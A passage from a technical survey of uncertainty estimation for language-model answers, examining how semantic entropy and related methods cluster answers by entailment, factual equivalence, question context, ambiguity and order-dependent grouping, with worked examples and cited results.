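| Falcon 40B Instruct, TriviaQA | 0.786 ± 0.030 | 0.804 ± 0.029 | 0.725 ± 0.030 |
| Llama 2 7B, SQuAD | 0.776 ± 0.029 | 0.773 ± 0.030 | 0.712 ± 0.032 |
| Llama 2 7B Chat, TriviaQA | 0.798 ± 0.023 | 0.790 ± 0.024 | 0.703 ± 0.027 |

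The confidence intervals for EVSE and semantic entropy overlap in every experiment, even for the largest gain. This doesn't rule out a real difference, because both scores rank the same 500 answers and much of the random variation affects them equally. The consistency of the gains is better evidence than any single gain. Kunitomo-Jacquin and colleagues found that EVSE's win rate against each of seven other methods was statistically significant. However, their test treats the 40 experiments as independent, which they aren't, because they involve ten related models answering the same four sets of questions. When they looked only at the instruction-tuned models, EVSE no longer had a significant lead over kernel language entropy, a method that uses degrees of similarity between answers.

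### Is the gain due to vagueness or to unobserved answers?

EVSE differs from semantic entropy in at least two ways that could explain the gain. It allows for vague answers, and it counts answers that the model did not give. We can recalculate the coronation example without the first change by treating "queen elizabeth" as a separate possibility that excludes Elizabeth II, or without the second by dividing by the total probability, as semantic entropy does.

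| | "Queen elizabeth" as a separate possibility | "Queen elizabeth" as a set |
|---|---|---|
| Unobserved answers ignored | 1.55 bits | 1.50 bits |
| Unobserved answers at 0.2 | 1.86 bits | 1.83 bits |
| Unobserved answers at 0.6 | 2.20 bits | 2.20 bits |

Allowing for vagueness changes the score by at most 0.05 bits, even in an example designed to include a vague answer, while counting unobserved answers changes it by 0.3 to 0.7 bits.

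The experiments don't separate the effects of the two changes. Kunitomo-Jacquin and colleagues report an ablation, a test that changes or removes part of a method to see what that part contributes. They replaced the entropy formula in step 5 with four alternatives from evidence theory, all of which performed worse, but every version started from the same masses. One alternative, Nguyen's entropy, comes close to separating them because it ignores the overlap between "queen elizabeth" and "queen elizabeth ii". However, it also treats the unobserved answers as their own category instead of dividing their mass, so it changes two things at once. A cleaner test would remove only the one-way relations.

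EVSE beats the unobserved probability alone in 33 of the 40 experiments, loses in six and ties in one, with an average gain of 3.7 points. So the clusters add something, but ordinary clusters with no one-way relations might add just as much. EVSE also drops the usual length correction when it computes an answer's probability, which further complicates the comparison with semantic entropy.

The short numerical answers to SVAMP's arithmetic problems leave little room for vagueness of the "Queen Elizabeth" kind. If handling vagueness caused most of EVSE's gain over semantic entropy, we would expect the gain to be small on SVAMP. But EVSE beat semantic entropy there with all ten models, by an average of 2.0 points, slightly more than on any of the other three data sets.

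Two of the paper's cases also involve no vagueness. When Falcon 40B Instruct was asked who created the fictional Sergeant Cuff, its answers all meant Charles Dickens, but the correct answer is Wilkie Collins. On another question, its answers all gave the right term, "albedo". Semantic entropy is zero in both cases, and *Semantic Energy* (2025) reports that in some data sets nearly half of the answers that repeat a single meaning are wrong. With one cluster, EVSE has two possibilities, the observed meaning and anything else, and splits the unobserved probability equally between them. That probability was 0.202 for Dickens, so the two possibilities get 0.899 and 0.101, which gives 0.47 bits. For "albedo" it was 0.099, which gives 0.28 bits. The wrong answer scores higher entirely because its unobserved probability is larger.

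One-way entailment can still be useful without counting unobserved answers. *Beyond Semantic Equivalence* (Dong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) adds the probability of each vague answer to every more specific answer that entails it, rescales the results to add up to one, and takes the entropy over the most specific answers only. With four answers of Elizabeth I, four of Elizabeth II and two of "Queen Elizabeth", each specific answer gets 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6, which rescales to 0.5. The entropy is 1 bit, so the vague answers neither add to the disagreement nor hide it. In the coronation example, Elizabeth II is the only specific Elizabeth, so that answer receives all the vague answer's probability and the entropy is 1.30 bits, the same as joining the two. A second version of the score also increases the entropy when the remaining answers contradict one another.

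For Falcon 7B Instruct on Natural Questions, Dong and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.681 for semantic entropy, 0.735 with one-way entailment added, and 0.752 with the penalty for contradictions as well. The interval for semantic entropy is ± 0.053, so this one case is weak evidence of an improvement. EVSE gained only 0.6 points over semantic entropy with the same model and data set, but the two studies used different prompts and graders. Dong and colleagues asked for complete sentences, which make it more likely that one answer entails another. Their NLI model found at least one such relation in an average of 64% of TriviaQA questions and 93% of SQuAD questions across eight models. Their full score does slightly worse than semantic entropy in some of their results, such as 0.862 against 0.866 for Qwen3-32B on TriviaQA, although they write that it never does worse.

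### Short answers and token probabilities

EVSE is suitable only for short answers. Long answers have such small probabilities that five of them may account for almost none of the total probability, even when nearly all of it belongs to answers with the same meaning. The unsampled answers include rephrasings of the sampled ones, and EVSE can't distinguish these from answers with a different meaning. Differences in wording therefore raise the score again, which semantic entropy was meant to prevent.

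In one of the paper's examples, Falcon 40B Instruct was asked which mountain's peak is farthest from the centre of the Earth, and the unobserved answers had a probability of 0.998. EVSE was 2.58 bits, about the entropy of six equally likely possibilities ($\log_2 6$). When nearly all the probability is on unobserved answers, the score depends on how many possibilities the method lists and hardly at all on how often the model gave each answer. The high score was appropriate here because the model said Mount Everest and the correct answer is Chimborazo, but a long correct answer could get a similar score. The usual correction for length doesn't fix this, because the corrected values leave no meaningful remainder for the unobserved answers.

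EVSE also requires the model's token probabilities, which some commercial services do not provide. Counting how often each answer appears can't replace them, because the counts contain no information about answers that never appeared. The method of Dong and colleagues doesn't need token probabilities, since it can use each cluster's share of the samples, as discrete semantic entropy does.

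## A name and a full sentence: correct answers with extra detail

"Elizabeth II" is more precise than "Queen Elizabeth" because it narrows down which monarch is meant. Other answers are longer only because they add something the question didn't ask about. In *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence*, Hoche, Guimard and Franchi (2026) give the example of a model asked who wrote *The Origin of Species*. One answer is "Charles Darwin," and another is "The Origin of Species was written by Charles Darwin, who published it in 1859."

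Both answers name the same author. Given the question, the long answer entails the short one but isn't entailed by it, so mutual entailment puts them in separate clusters, as it does with a date and its year.

Each new detail can create another cluster. Suppose ten answers all name Darwin, but four give only his name, three add the date, and three add that he was an English naturalist. The clusters have four, three and three members, and the discrete semantic entropy is about 1.09, although every answer gives the right author.

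Additions like these are a common reason why correct answers differ from reference answers. For *CFMatch* (2024), a study of automatic grading, two annotators examined 250 answers and found that 52.4% were correct but added information. One was "Elizabeth Hartman played the role of Selina D'Arcy", for which the reference was just "Selina D'Arcy". The answers came from a search for cases on which the study's automatic graders disagreed, so the share among ordinary answers may be quite different.

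### A thousand pairs of correct answers

Hoche and colleagues measured how an NLI model scores such pairs. They sampled 20 answers to each question in NQ-Open, a set of questions from Natural Questions. A language model compared every answer with the reference, and they discarded the ones it marked wrong. They then paired the shortest remaining answer to each question with the longest, which gave 1,000 pairs. The NLI model's probability of entailment, averaged over both directions and all pairs, was 0.291. An encoder they had trained to compare answers gave the same pairs an average score of 0.801.

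These two numbers are on different scales. The first is a probability, and the second is a cosine similarity, which measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction and ranges from −1 to 1. Comparing the encoder's 0.801 with its score on contradictory answers is more informative. When Hoche and colleagues had a model rewrite correct answers to change the key fact, for example by replacing Darwin with Alfred Wallace, the encoder gave the original and rewritten answers an average similarity of 0.45. They place two answers in one cluster if the similarity is above 0.5, so both averages are on the correct side of the threshold. But 0.45 is close enough to 0.5 that some of the contradictory pairs probably scored above it. They don't give the NLI model's score on the rewritten pairs, so we can't tell whether it or the encoder separates equivalent answers from contradictory ones more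 reliably.

The encoder also had an advantage, because it was trained partly to give high scores to pairs of correct answers to other NQ-Open questions. The test pairs were deliberately the shortest and longest of up to 20 answers. Two answers picked at random would usually be closer in length, so 0.291 doesn't measure how the NLI model scores a typical pair.

The extra detail to which Hoche and colleagues attribute the low score blocks entailment in only one direction, so it can't be the whole explanation. If the NLI model had been right about every pair like the Darwin one, it would have given a probability near 1 from long to short and near 0 from short to long, for an average of about 0.5. The actual average was 0.291, which means that the two directions add up to 0.582 and the long-to-short average was at most 0.582. The model must therefore have missed many entailments that do hold.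 Some pairs may also have had no extra detail. Hoche and colleagues illustrate the same test with "It is Paris." and "The capital city of France is indeed Paris.", which entail each other once the question is known. Separating these two answers is a mistake, whereas separating the Darwin answers is a correct application of the definition. The average doesn't show how many pairs were of each kind.

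A low probability can still be useful if wrong answers get even lower ones. In *SePer*, a method for measuring how much retrieved documents help a language model, Dai, Xu and colleagues (2025) compared answers from five systems with reference answers, using the same NLI model as Hoche and colleagues' baselines. The results agreed well with human annotators' judgements, with F1 scores (a measure that penalises both wrong matches and missed ones) between 91.2 and 98.5 out of 100. One version of their method checks only whether the answer entails the reference, so extra detail in the answer doesn't count against it. Clustering can't use this one-way check, because none of the sampled answers is a reference answer.

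### The same answer to the question asked

Hoche and colleagues conclude that mutual entailment is the wrong relation for this purpose. They propose *factual equivalence*, which two answers have if they give the same factual answer to the question. "Charles Darwin." and the sentence with the date are factually equivalent as answers to "Who wrote it?" but not to "Who wrote it, and when?"

People's judgements often follow a looser standard than mutual entailment too. In the sentence pairs described in *Paraphrasing, textual entailment, and semantic similarity above word level* (2022), annotators found entailment in only one direction for 28% of the pairs they considered paraphrases, and no entailment for another 8%. But 94% of the pairs with entailment in both directions were paraphrases. So mutual entailment was good evidence that two sentences meant the same, but its absence was much weaker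 evidence that they didn't. The study used a relaxed definition of paraphrase, which partly explains why so many paraphrases lacked mutual entailment.

Researchers also use the looser standard when grading answers. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (2025) told its annotators to decide whether an answer had the same meaning as the reference "regardless of additional details". An annotator following this instruction accepts both Darwin answers, so if the clustering separates them, the split counts as a false alarm in the evaluation.

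To train their encoder, Hoche and colleagues needed many pairs of answers with the same meaning, but they didn't want to pay people to label them. They assumed instead that all correct answers to a question have the same meaning, whatever their length or wording. If $g_x(y)$ is the meaning of answer $y$ to question $x$, and $C_i = 1$ when answer $i$ is correct, the assumption is

$$C_i = C_j = 1 \;\Rightarrow\; g_x(y_i) = g_x(y_j).$$

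A correct answer and a wrong one must differ in meaning. The encoder trains on groups of three answers to the same question, two correct and one wrong, and learns to give the two correct answers a higher similarity than a correct and a wrong one. Training never treats two wrong answers as agreeing, because they can be wrong in different ways. Replacing the usual method of comparing answers with this encoder improved detection of wrong answers in 120 of 126 comparisons.

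Hoche and colleagues give one example to show that the encoder has learned to recognise matching answers rather than correct ones. The similarity of "The capital of France is Madrid." and "Madrid is the capital of France." is 0.980, almost the same as the 0.975 for the corresponding sentences about Paris. This is an easy case, since the two sentences contain the same words in a different order.

### Io, Europa and other right answers

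The training assumption fails when a question has several right answers. "Io" and "Europa" are both correct if someone asks a model to name a moon of Jupiter, but they are different moons, so they don't meet the definition of factual equivalence. The training assumption treats them as the same answer, so the encoder may learn a different relation from the one it is supposed to measure.

*MAQA* (2024), a collection of questions with several answers, notes that Natural Questions and TriviaQA both contain such questions. NQ-Open comes from Natural Questions, so the training data probably includes some, but Hoche and colleagues don't say how many. The effect of each question depends on its reference answer. If the reference listed both moons, the encoder would learn to treat "Io" and "Europa" as the same answer. If it listed only Io, the grader would probably mark "Europa" wrong, and the encoder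 would learn to separate the two, but for the wrong reason. The same problem could affect the 1,000 test pairs. If the shortest answer named one moon and the longest another, a low score from the NLI model would be correct.

Using factual equivalence as defined, without the training assumption, doesn't solve the problem of several right answers either. In *Why Don't You Know?*, Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026) wrote two versions of each of 539 questions, one with a single right answer and one with several, such as "Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War." They scored each uncertainty method by discarding the most uncertain answers first and measuring how much the quality of the rest improved, on a scale where 0 is no better than discarding at random and 1 is a perfect ordering. Averaged over five models, semantic entropy scored 0.589 on the questions with one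 right answer and 0.429 on those with several.

Clustering isn't the main cause of this drop, since the probability of the whole answer, which involves no clustering, fell from 0.580 to 0.417. If a model gives $N$ right answers equally often, each has a probability of $1/N$ and the entropy is $\ln N$. For the two factions this is about 0.69, the same as for a model that gives one right answer and one wrong answer equally often.

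Putting all the correct answers in one cluster would remove this false alarm. Dai and colleagues suggest something close to this when they give three names as equally correct answers to the question of whom Einstein worked with in 1933, and say all three should count as the same event. But they also define equivalence as mutual entailment, which would separate the names of different people. For their purpose, researchers can compare each cluster with a list of correct answers and add up the probabilities of the clusters that match. Someone using a method to detect errors has no such list, and with one could check the answer directly without sampling nine more.

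### Details that nobody checks

Factual equivalence ignores extra detail, even when that detail is false. Suppose two answers name Darwin, but one dates the book to 1859 and the other, wrongly, to 1869. Both give the same answer to the question, so a judge that checks only for factual equivalence groups them together and reports perfect agreement. A user who copies the second answer will get the date wrong.

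The training data contains the same problem. The grader compared each answer only with the reference, which for this question would be the author's name. Two answers with conflicting dates could therefore both pass as correct, and the encoder would then be trained to ignore the conflict. Hoche and colleagues describe the extra detail in their test pairs as correct, but their procedure doesn't establish this. The encoder does seem to focus on the fact in question. In 232 correct answers to TriviaQA questions, the token with the greatest weight was part of the reference answer 72% of the time, compared with 3.9% for a token chosen at random.

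The table shows how an ideal judge would treat three pairs of answers under each relation. The last column gives the relation implied by the training assumption when the grader checks only the author or the moon.

| Pair of answers | Mutual entailment | Factual equivalence | Both marked correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Charles Darwin" and Darwin with the date 1859 | Separate | Together | Together |
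| Darwin with 1859 and Darwin with 1869 | Separate | Together | Together |
| "Io" and "Europa" | Separate | Separate | Together |

Bulian, Buck and colleagues (2022), in *Tomayto, Tomahto. Beyond Token-level Answer Equivalence for Question Answering Evaluation*, had already proposed a relation that takes some account of added detail. To grade answers against a reference, they accept a new answer if it contains at least as much relevant information as the reference and adds nothing misleading or excessively superfluous. What counts as relevant depends on the question. When the question was what a Turing machine emulates "in the most basic sense", the reference was "a computer", and they count "a very robust and flexible simplification of a computer" as more informative than the reference. Raters accepted 55% of the answers that didn't match the reference exactly, and two ratings of the same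 pair agreed 92% of the time.

This relation is deliberately one-way, because an answer can be better than the reference. One could adapt it for clustering by requiring each answer to be an acceptable replacement for the other. The short and long Darwin answers would then probably share a cluster, since the date is irrelevant to the question but not excessive. The two Turing machine answers would be in separate clusters, because the shorter one leaves out relevant information. A false date would count as misleading, and Bulian and colleagues gave their raters a Wikipedia passage to check against. A judge that sees only the question and two sampled answers can detect that their dates conflict, but may not be able to tell which is wrong.

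The choice between mutual entailment and factual equivalence should depend on what the user will do with the answer. Factual equivalence is better for a librarian who needs only the author's name for a catalogue, since disagreement about the date is irrelevant. If a curator will copy the whole sentence onto a museum label, every claim matters, so mutual entailment is safer. But mutual entailment is a crude check on the details, because entropy rises just as much when some answers omit a date as when they give conflicting dates. If four of ten answers give only Darwin's name, three add 1859 and three add 1869, the entropy is 1.09, the same as in the earlier example where no two answers conflicted.

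Differences in length might also reflect the model's confidence, as differences in granularity can. People often say more than they need when they are unsure, and *Verbosity ≠ Veracity* (2024) starts from the hypothesis that language models do the same. But separating short answers from long ones is a poor way to use that evidence, because a model that pads every answer with the same sentence would still appear perfectly consistent.

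A system that has to serve both the librarian and the curator can compute two results. It can group the answers by the fact the question asked for and report how well they agree on it, then check the added claims one by one, as Farquhar and colleagues do for biographies. For the Darwin answers, it would report full agreement on the author and give a separate warning if the dates conflicted.

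## One-word answers: meaning that depends on the question

The name "Charles Darwin" is neither true nor false on its own, so it entails nothing. It makes a claim about a book only when it answers a question such as who wrote *The Origin of Species*. Kuhn and colleagues give the example of "Paris.", which does not entail "The capital of France is Paris." because it is not a declarative sentence. As a reply to "What is the capital of France?", it does entail that sentence.

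One way to picture this is to treat the question as a statement with a gap, "The capital of France is ___", which the answer fills. The same word can fill other gaps. In reply to "Where did Chopin die?", "Paris" means that Chopin died in Paris, which implies nothing about capitals. For short answers, then, mutual entailment depends on the question as well as the two answers. If $[x, A]$ stands for the statement that answer A makes in reply to question $x$, then A and B match when

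$$[x, A] \models [x, B] \quad \text{and} \quad [x, B] \models [x, A].$$

The question turns "Paris" into a statement, which no list of background facts about France can do. Hoche and colleagues write one direction of the test as $x \land A \models B$, which treats the question like a background fact. It adds the question to the first answer as another premise and leaves the second answer bare. Taken literally, this formula can never hold when B is "Paris", because a bare name can't follow from anything. The question has to be combined with both answers, as it is when they describe the test in words.

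### How the judge receives the question

Both kinds of judge receive the question, but in different forms. An NLI model gets "What is the capital of France? Paris." as one of its two texts and must infer that "Paris" answers the question. The language-model prompt that Farquhar and colleagues used explicitly labels the two texts as possible answers to the question.

The judge sometimes needs more than the last question to interpret an answer. CoQA's questions form a conversation about a passage, and a follow-up such as "And where?" doesn't show what the answer "Paris" means unless the judge also sees the previous turn. Kuhn and colleagues gave the answering model the passage and the earlier turns, but they describe the judge's input only as pairs of questions and answers.

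Researchers can avoid much of the problem by asking for answers in complete sentences. In their main experiments, Farquhar and colleagues told the model to reply in "a single brief but complete sentence", so most answers should make sense without the question. For biographies, they asked for as few words as possible, and the judge had to compare these fragments with a full sentence containing the original claim. They relaxed the two-way test for this task.

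### A bare name and a full sentence

Hoche and colleagues tested this kind of comparison. They had Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, answer questions from NQ-Open and kept the answers that a grader marked correct. They then paired each answer with the data set's reference answer, which is usually just a name. One pair is "The capital of France is Paris." and "Paris". Across 1,000 such pairs, the NLI model's mean score was only 0.27.

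They attribute the low score to the model's training data. They argue that a model trained on MNLI, which consists of text that people wrote or annotated, is tuned to complete, grammatical sentences. A bare name, or a question followed by a name, is unlike the training examples, so the model may treat a difference in form as a difference in meaning.

This explanation is plausible, but the test doesn't rule out others. Hoche and colleagues don't specify whether they gave the NLI model the question in this test. If they didn't, a low score is correct, because "Paris" alone entails nothing. Some of the sentences probably also contained extra detail, but if the score averages both directions, that can't fully explain such a low figure, just as it couldn't for the short and long answers.

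The same pairs were also difficult for methods that don't use MNLI. A general sentence encoder, which compares overall similarity without using the question, scored them 0.36. The encoder that Hoche and colleagues trained does use the question, and its training data included fragments among the sampled answers, but it scored the pairs only 0.57. This is above its threshold of 0.5 for putting two answers in one cluster, but much closer to its score for contradictory answers (0.45) than to its score for short and long correct answers (0.80). Much of the difficulty may come from the difference in form itself, regardless of the training data.

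How much this harms clustering depends on how often a sample mixes names with sentences. If all ten answers are just "Paris", or all ten are sentences, the judge never has to match a name with a sentence. Most TriviaQA answers are short, and when Kuhn and colleagues checked their NLI model by hand on that data set, with the question joined to each answer, it was right more than nine times out of ten. Hoche and colleagues did not limit the length or form of the answers in their main experiments, yet raising the encoder's threshold from 0.5 to 0.7 improved the mean AUROC of discrete semantic entropy from 0.724 to 0.751. The stricter threshold would separate the average name from its sentence, so either such pairs were uncommon or separating them did less harm than merging answers that differed in meaning.

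### Taking the question away

To measure how much the question contributes, Hoche and colleagues trained and tested a second version of their encoder on answers alone. They computed an uncertainty score directly from the similarities between answers, without forming clusters. The mean AUROC over 18 combinations of model and data set fell from 0.759 with the question to 0.742 without it.

The paper's main text reports a drop in all 18 combinations, but its appendix reports a drop in "almost every one". The published averages fall for each of the six data sets and each of the six models. The smallest drop is 0.006, on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts, and the largest is 0.026, on a set of deliberately difficult questions about images. The effect therefore seems consistent, though it is much smaller than the improvement from training the encoder. Even without the question,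 the trained encoder did much better than the same encoder before training, which scored 0.679.

An entailment judge needs the question more than the similarity score tested in the experiment did, because similarity, unlike entailment, makes sense for fragments. An encoder can score "Paris" as similar to "It's Paris" and different from "Rome" without the question. All the answers it compares reply to the same question, so it never has to distinguish "Paris" the capital from "Paris" the place where Chopin died. Many of the unconstrained answers were probably also full sentences, which repeat the relevant part of the question. When an NLI model receives "Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris." without the question, the correct label is "neutral", even though the two responses give the same answer.

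### Questions with more than one reading

Joining the question to the answers fixes their meaning only if the question has one meaning. Vashurin, Seleznyov and colleagues (2026), in *Specification-Aware Predictive Uncertainty Decomposition*, give the example "Who won the race?", where the user hasn't specified which race. Suppose a club held two races last year, and Anna won the first and Carla the second. If a model answers "Anna" and then "last year's winner", the two answers name the same person if the user meant the first race, but different people if the user meant the second. Even a judge given last year's results can't decide whether the answers match unless it is also told which race the user meant.

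The BSkyB question is similarly ambiguous, since "when" can mean "in what year" or "on what date". Vashurin and colleagues list this case in their instructions for finding ambiguous questions. If a judge reads the question one way for one pair of answers and another way for the next, its matches may not form consistent clusters.

Vashurin and colleagues used clarified questions to separate disagreement caused by ambiguity from other disagreement. GPT-5.6 Luna, a language model from OpenAI, rewrote each question five times, with instructions to resolve any ambiguity or return the question unchanged. Several models then answered each version ten times. The researchers pooled all the answers and clustered them once, using DeBERTa-large and mutual entailment. They also computed each model's probability for every pooled answer under every version of the question, so that an answer sampled under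 one reading could also count under the others.

For a single model, let $p_z$ be the distribution over clusters when the question has reading $z$, and let $\bar{p}$ be the average of these distributions over $K$ readings. The *specification uncertainty* is

$$H(\bar{p}) - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{z} H(p_z),$$

where $H$ is the entropy. With several models, the method averages this quantity over them. Suppose a model always answers "Anna" when asked about the first race and "Ben" when asked about the second. Each reading has an entropy of 0, but the average distribution is half Anna and half Ben, with an entropy of about 0.69. The specification uncertainty is therefore 0.69, and asking the user which race they meant would remove all the disagreement. If the model instead gives each name half the time for either race, the average distribution still has an entropy of 0.69, but so does each reading.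 The specification uncertainty is then 0, and clarifying the question wouldn't help.

This calculation needs the same clusters for every reading, since otherwise the entropies would be taken over different sets of possibilities. "Anna" and "last year's winner" must therefore be together for both races or apart for both, even if they name the same person in only one. Vashurin and colleagues describe the NLI model's input as the two answers and don't mention the question. Grouping the answers separately under each clarified question would let the clusters differ between races, but someone would then have to decide which clusters correspond across readings.

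They tested the method on AmbigQA, a set of questions people typed into Google. Annotators listed the possible readings of each question. Of the 1,971 questions, 1,141 were ambiguous and 830 were not. The table gives the AUROC for telling ambiguous questions from unambiguous ones, and for finding wrong answers among the unambiguous ones. "Ordinary entropy" is the semantic entropy of the models' combined answers to the original question.

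| Answering models | Ambiguity: ordinary entropy | Ambiguity: specification | Errors: ordinary entropy | Errors: specification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five copies of Gemma E2B | 0.50 | 0.66 | 0.84 | 0.53 |
| Five copies of Gemma E4B | 0.49 | 0.67 | 0.84 | 0.55 |
| Four different models | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.77 | 0.72 |

Ordinary semantic entropy was good at detecting errors but no better than guessing at detecting ambiguity. The models answered only 22% to 34% of the original questions correctly, so their answers probably already varied so much from lack of knowledge that the extra variation from ambiguity didn't show. Users therefore can't tell from high entropy alone whether to distrust the model or rephrase the question.

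Specification uncertainty did better, but 0.60 to 0.67 is still a weak result, and the clusters may not account for all of it. If GPT-5.6 Luna detects no ambiguity, it returns five identical questions, and the score should be close to zero whatever the answers are. The score therefore partly reflects whether Luna detects ambiguity in the question. A useful comparison would be to count how many of the five rewrites changed the question.

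The rewrites also seem to have supplied facts. With the smaller Gemma models, combining the answers to the clarified questions raised accuracy on ambiguous questions from 21.7% to 32.0%. But accuracy rose about as much on unambiguous questions, from 22.5% to 32.7%, even though they needed no clarification. Some of this gain may come from combining more answers. Another likely cause is that Luna, which the researchers told to add only conditions grounded in real-world facts, included part of the answer in the rewritten questions. If so, the five sets of answers can differ because the hints differ.

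### When entailment holds between different statements

A judge needs the question to interpret a fragment, but with too much context it finds entailment between answers that have little to do with each other. In the formula with background knowledge $K$, answer A entails answer B if B follows from A and $K$ together. If B follows from $K$ alone, A entails B whatever A is.

Suppose a passage reports that Anna won the race and broke the club record. Asked what Anna did, a model answers "She won" in one sample and "She broke the club record" in another. Neither answer entails the other, since a runner can win in a slow time or break the record and still finish second. But if $K$ includes the passage, both answers follow from $K$, so each entails the other given $K$ and they fall in the same cluster.

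Wrong answers also entail each other if a strictly logical judge can see the passage. "She came second" and "She withdrew" both contradict the passage, and in classical logic a contradiction entails everything. The judge would therefore put all the answers that the passage supports in one cluster and all those it contradicts in another. The clusters would show only whether the answers are right, so a model that gave ten different wrong answers would appear perfectly consistent. The remedy is to give the judge enough context to understand the question but not the material that answers it.

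No such remedy exists for *necessary truths*, which are true in every possible situation. The number 391 is odd, and it is not prime, because it equals 17 × 23. Both facts hold in every situation, so "391 is odd" and "391 is not prime" entail each other in strict logic, though they clearly mean different things. Necessary falsehoods have the same problem. If a model is asked for 17 × 23 and answers 381 once and 401 once, neither answer is true in any situation, so the two wrong answers match by the strict definition. Philosophers call distinctions that logical equivalence misses *hyperintensional*.

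Androutsopoulos and Malakasiotis's looser definition, based on what a reader would infer, handles these cases better. A reader who trusts the statement that 17 × 23 is 381 would not infer that it is 401, and one who learns that 391 is odd would not infer from this that it isn't prime. NLI models learn from human judgements of this kind, so we should expect them to treat 381 and 401 as different answers, except where their general trouble with numbers interferes. If a language model is the judge and has learned that 391 isn't prime, it may wrongly assess whether that statement is true instead of whether it follows from 391 being odd.

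The definition's wording changed between the two papers that established the method. Kuhn and colleagues wrote that two texts mean the same "if and only if" they entail each other. Farquhar and colleagues wrote "only if", which makes mutual entailment necessary but not sufficient, and added that it does not always guarantee equivalent meanings. Their procedure still puts any two answers that pass the test in the same cluster.

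The gap is easy to close for questions with a single numerical answer, because ordinary code can compare the numbers, but it is harder to close for explanations. A student who asks why 391 isn't prime might get the answer "because 17 divides it" from one sample and "because its digits add up to 13" from another. The digits do add up to 13, but that doesn't explain why 391 isn't prime, since 67 has the same digit sum and is prime. Strict logic can't distinguish the two facts about 391, so a judge has to compare the reasons themselves.

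## Near-equivalent answers in a chain: when the grouping depends on order

The difference between two answers can also be too small to matter. A judge that overlooks small differences may match answer A with B and B with C, but not A with C. The usual clustering procedure doesn't account for this, because it compares a new answer with only one member of each cluster.

Under strict mutual entailment, comparing a new answer with one member of a group is enough to decide whether the answer belongs to that group. Suppose A and B entail each other, B and C entail each other, and the question and background knowledge stay the same. If A is true, B must be true, and if B is true, C must be true, so A entails C. The same argument in reverse shows that C entails A, and it extends to chains of any length.

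### Why a judge's verdicts don't form chains

One reason the grouping can depend on order is that the judge makes mistakes. Suppose the answers are "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris." All three mean the same, but NLI models often fail to match a bare name with a full sentence. If the judge matches "It's Paris" with each of the others but doesn't match "Paris" with "The capital of France is Paris", its verdicts are not transitive. Wrong matches have the same effect. A judge may wrongly match 19 December with 20 December, and 20 December with 21 December, but still separate the 19th from the 21st.

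When small differences are tolerated, it can also be reasonable to judge that A means the same as B and B the same as C, but that A and C differ. Someone planning a cycling trip may not care whether a route is 100 or 104 km long, or 104 or 108, but may care about the difference between 100 and 108. The sorites paradox in philosophy follows the same pattern, in which removing one grain from a heap always seems to leave a heap, but removing enough grains leaves nothing.

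The judge may also interpret the context differently from one pair to the next. In the earlier example of the club's two races, it could match "Anna" with "last year's winner" by taking the context to mean the first race, then match "last year's winner" with "Carla" by taking it to mean the second. But "Anna" and "Carla" don't match for either race.

### One sample, six orders

Suppose a model gives three answers for the length of a canal: 100, 104 and 108 km. The judge accepts differences of up to 5%. It matches 100 with 104 and 104 with 108, since each pair differs by about 4%, but it separates 100 from 108, which differ by about 8%.

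If 100 comes first, it represents the first cluster. The answer 104 joins it, but 108 doesn't match 100 and opens a second cluster, so the discrete semantic entropy is 0.64. If 104 comes first, both of the other answers match it, so there is one cluster and the entropy is 0. Of the six possible orders, the two that start with 104 give an entropy of 0, and the other four give 0.64.

Drawing more answers doesn't remove the problem. Suppose ten answers contain 100 km four times, 104 km twice and 108 km four times. If a 104 comes first, which happens in a fifth of random orders, the entropy is 0. Otherwise, the clusters have six and four members and the entropy is 0.67. Shuffling the same answers and clustering them again could therefore make the model look divided when it had looked perfectly consistent before.

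Two other rules for forming clusters are common in statistics. *Connected components* puts two answers together if any chain of matches joins them. *Complete agreement* requires every member of a cluster to match every other member. The table applies all three rules to the canal example.

| Rule | A new answer joins if it matches | 100 km first | 104 km first |
|---|---|---|---|
| First representative | The first member | Two clusters, 0.64 | One cluster, 0 |
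| Connected components | Any member | One cluster, 0 | One cluster, 0 |
| Complete agreement | Every member | Two clusters, 0.64 | Two clusters, 0.64 |

Connected components gives the same clusters in any order, but it is prone to false merges. Suppose the ten answers are 100, 104, 108 and so on up to 136 km. Each is within 5% of the next, so they form one cluster with an entropy of 0, although the longest is 36% greater than the shortest. The first-representative rule gives four or five clusters here, depending on the order. Every member of a cluster has to match its representative, so no two members are more than two matches apart.

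Complete agreement errs towards false splits, and it doesn't settle whether 104 km belongs with 100 km or 108 km. With one answer of each length, the entropy is 0.64 either way. But suppose the sample contains 100 km five times, 104 km twice and 108 km three times. Grouping 104 with 100 gives clusters of seven and three, an entropy of 0.61 and a largest-cluster share of 70%. Grouping it with 108 gives two clusters of five, an entropy of 0.69 and a share of 50%. The rule needs a tie-break, and if that uses the order of the answers, the score still depends on order.

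The best grouping rule depends on which verdict is wrong. If two answers should count as the same only when they mean exactly the same, a judge that matches A with B and B with C but not A with C has made at least one mistake. The three verdicts alone aren't enough to identify it. Connected components overrides the verdict that A and C don't match, which is right for the three Paris answers, where the judge missed a real match. Complete agreement overrides one of the two matches, which is right if the difference between 100 and 108 km matters. The first-representative rule leaves one pair unjudged, and the order of the answers determines which pair that is.

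### The rules in use

Kuhn and colleagues use the first-representative rule, as does *SENECA*. *Credal Large Language Models* instead uses the most probable answer as the representative, so the result no longer depends on which answer the model gave first. In the canal example, however, this rule would still give one cluster if 104 km were the most probable answer and two if 100 or 108 km were.

Several recent systems use connected components. In *HEDGE*, Gautam, Riegler and Halvorsen (2025) test models that answer questions about medical images. They pool the answers to the original image and to distorted copies of it, link any two answers that entail each other, and put each chain of linked answers in one cluster. They add a contradiction filter to keep answers with opposite meanings apart. Such a filter protects against long chains only if it also checks pairs that the judge did not link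 directly.

Replacing entailment with another measure of similarity doesn't prevent chains. In a second version of their method, Gautam and colleagues represent each answer as a vector and link two answers if their similarity reaches a threshold. They also link each answer to its nearest neighbours, whatever the similarity. Even an answer unlike all the others is therefore linked to at least one of them, which makes false merges more likely.

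Chains matter in a different way when the clusters help to train a model. Hu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agentic Reasoning with Retrieval via Synthetic Semantic Information Gain Reward*, train a language model to search for useful documents. The model answers a question with and without the documents it retrieved, and its reward depends on how much the documents raise the probability of the correct cluster. If $c^*$ is that cluster, the reward is

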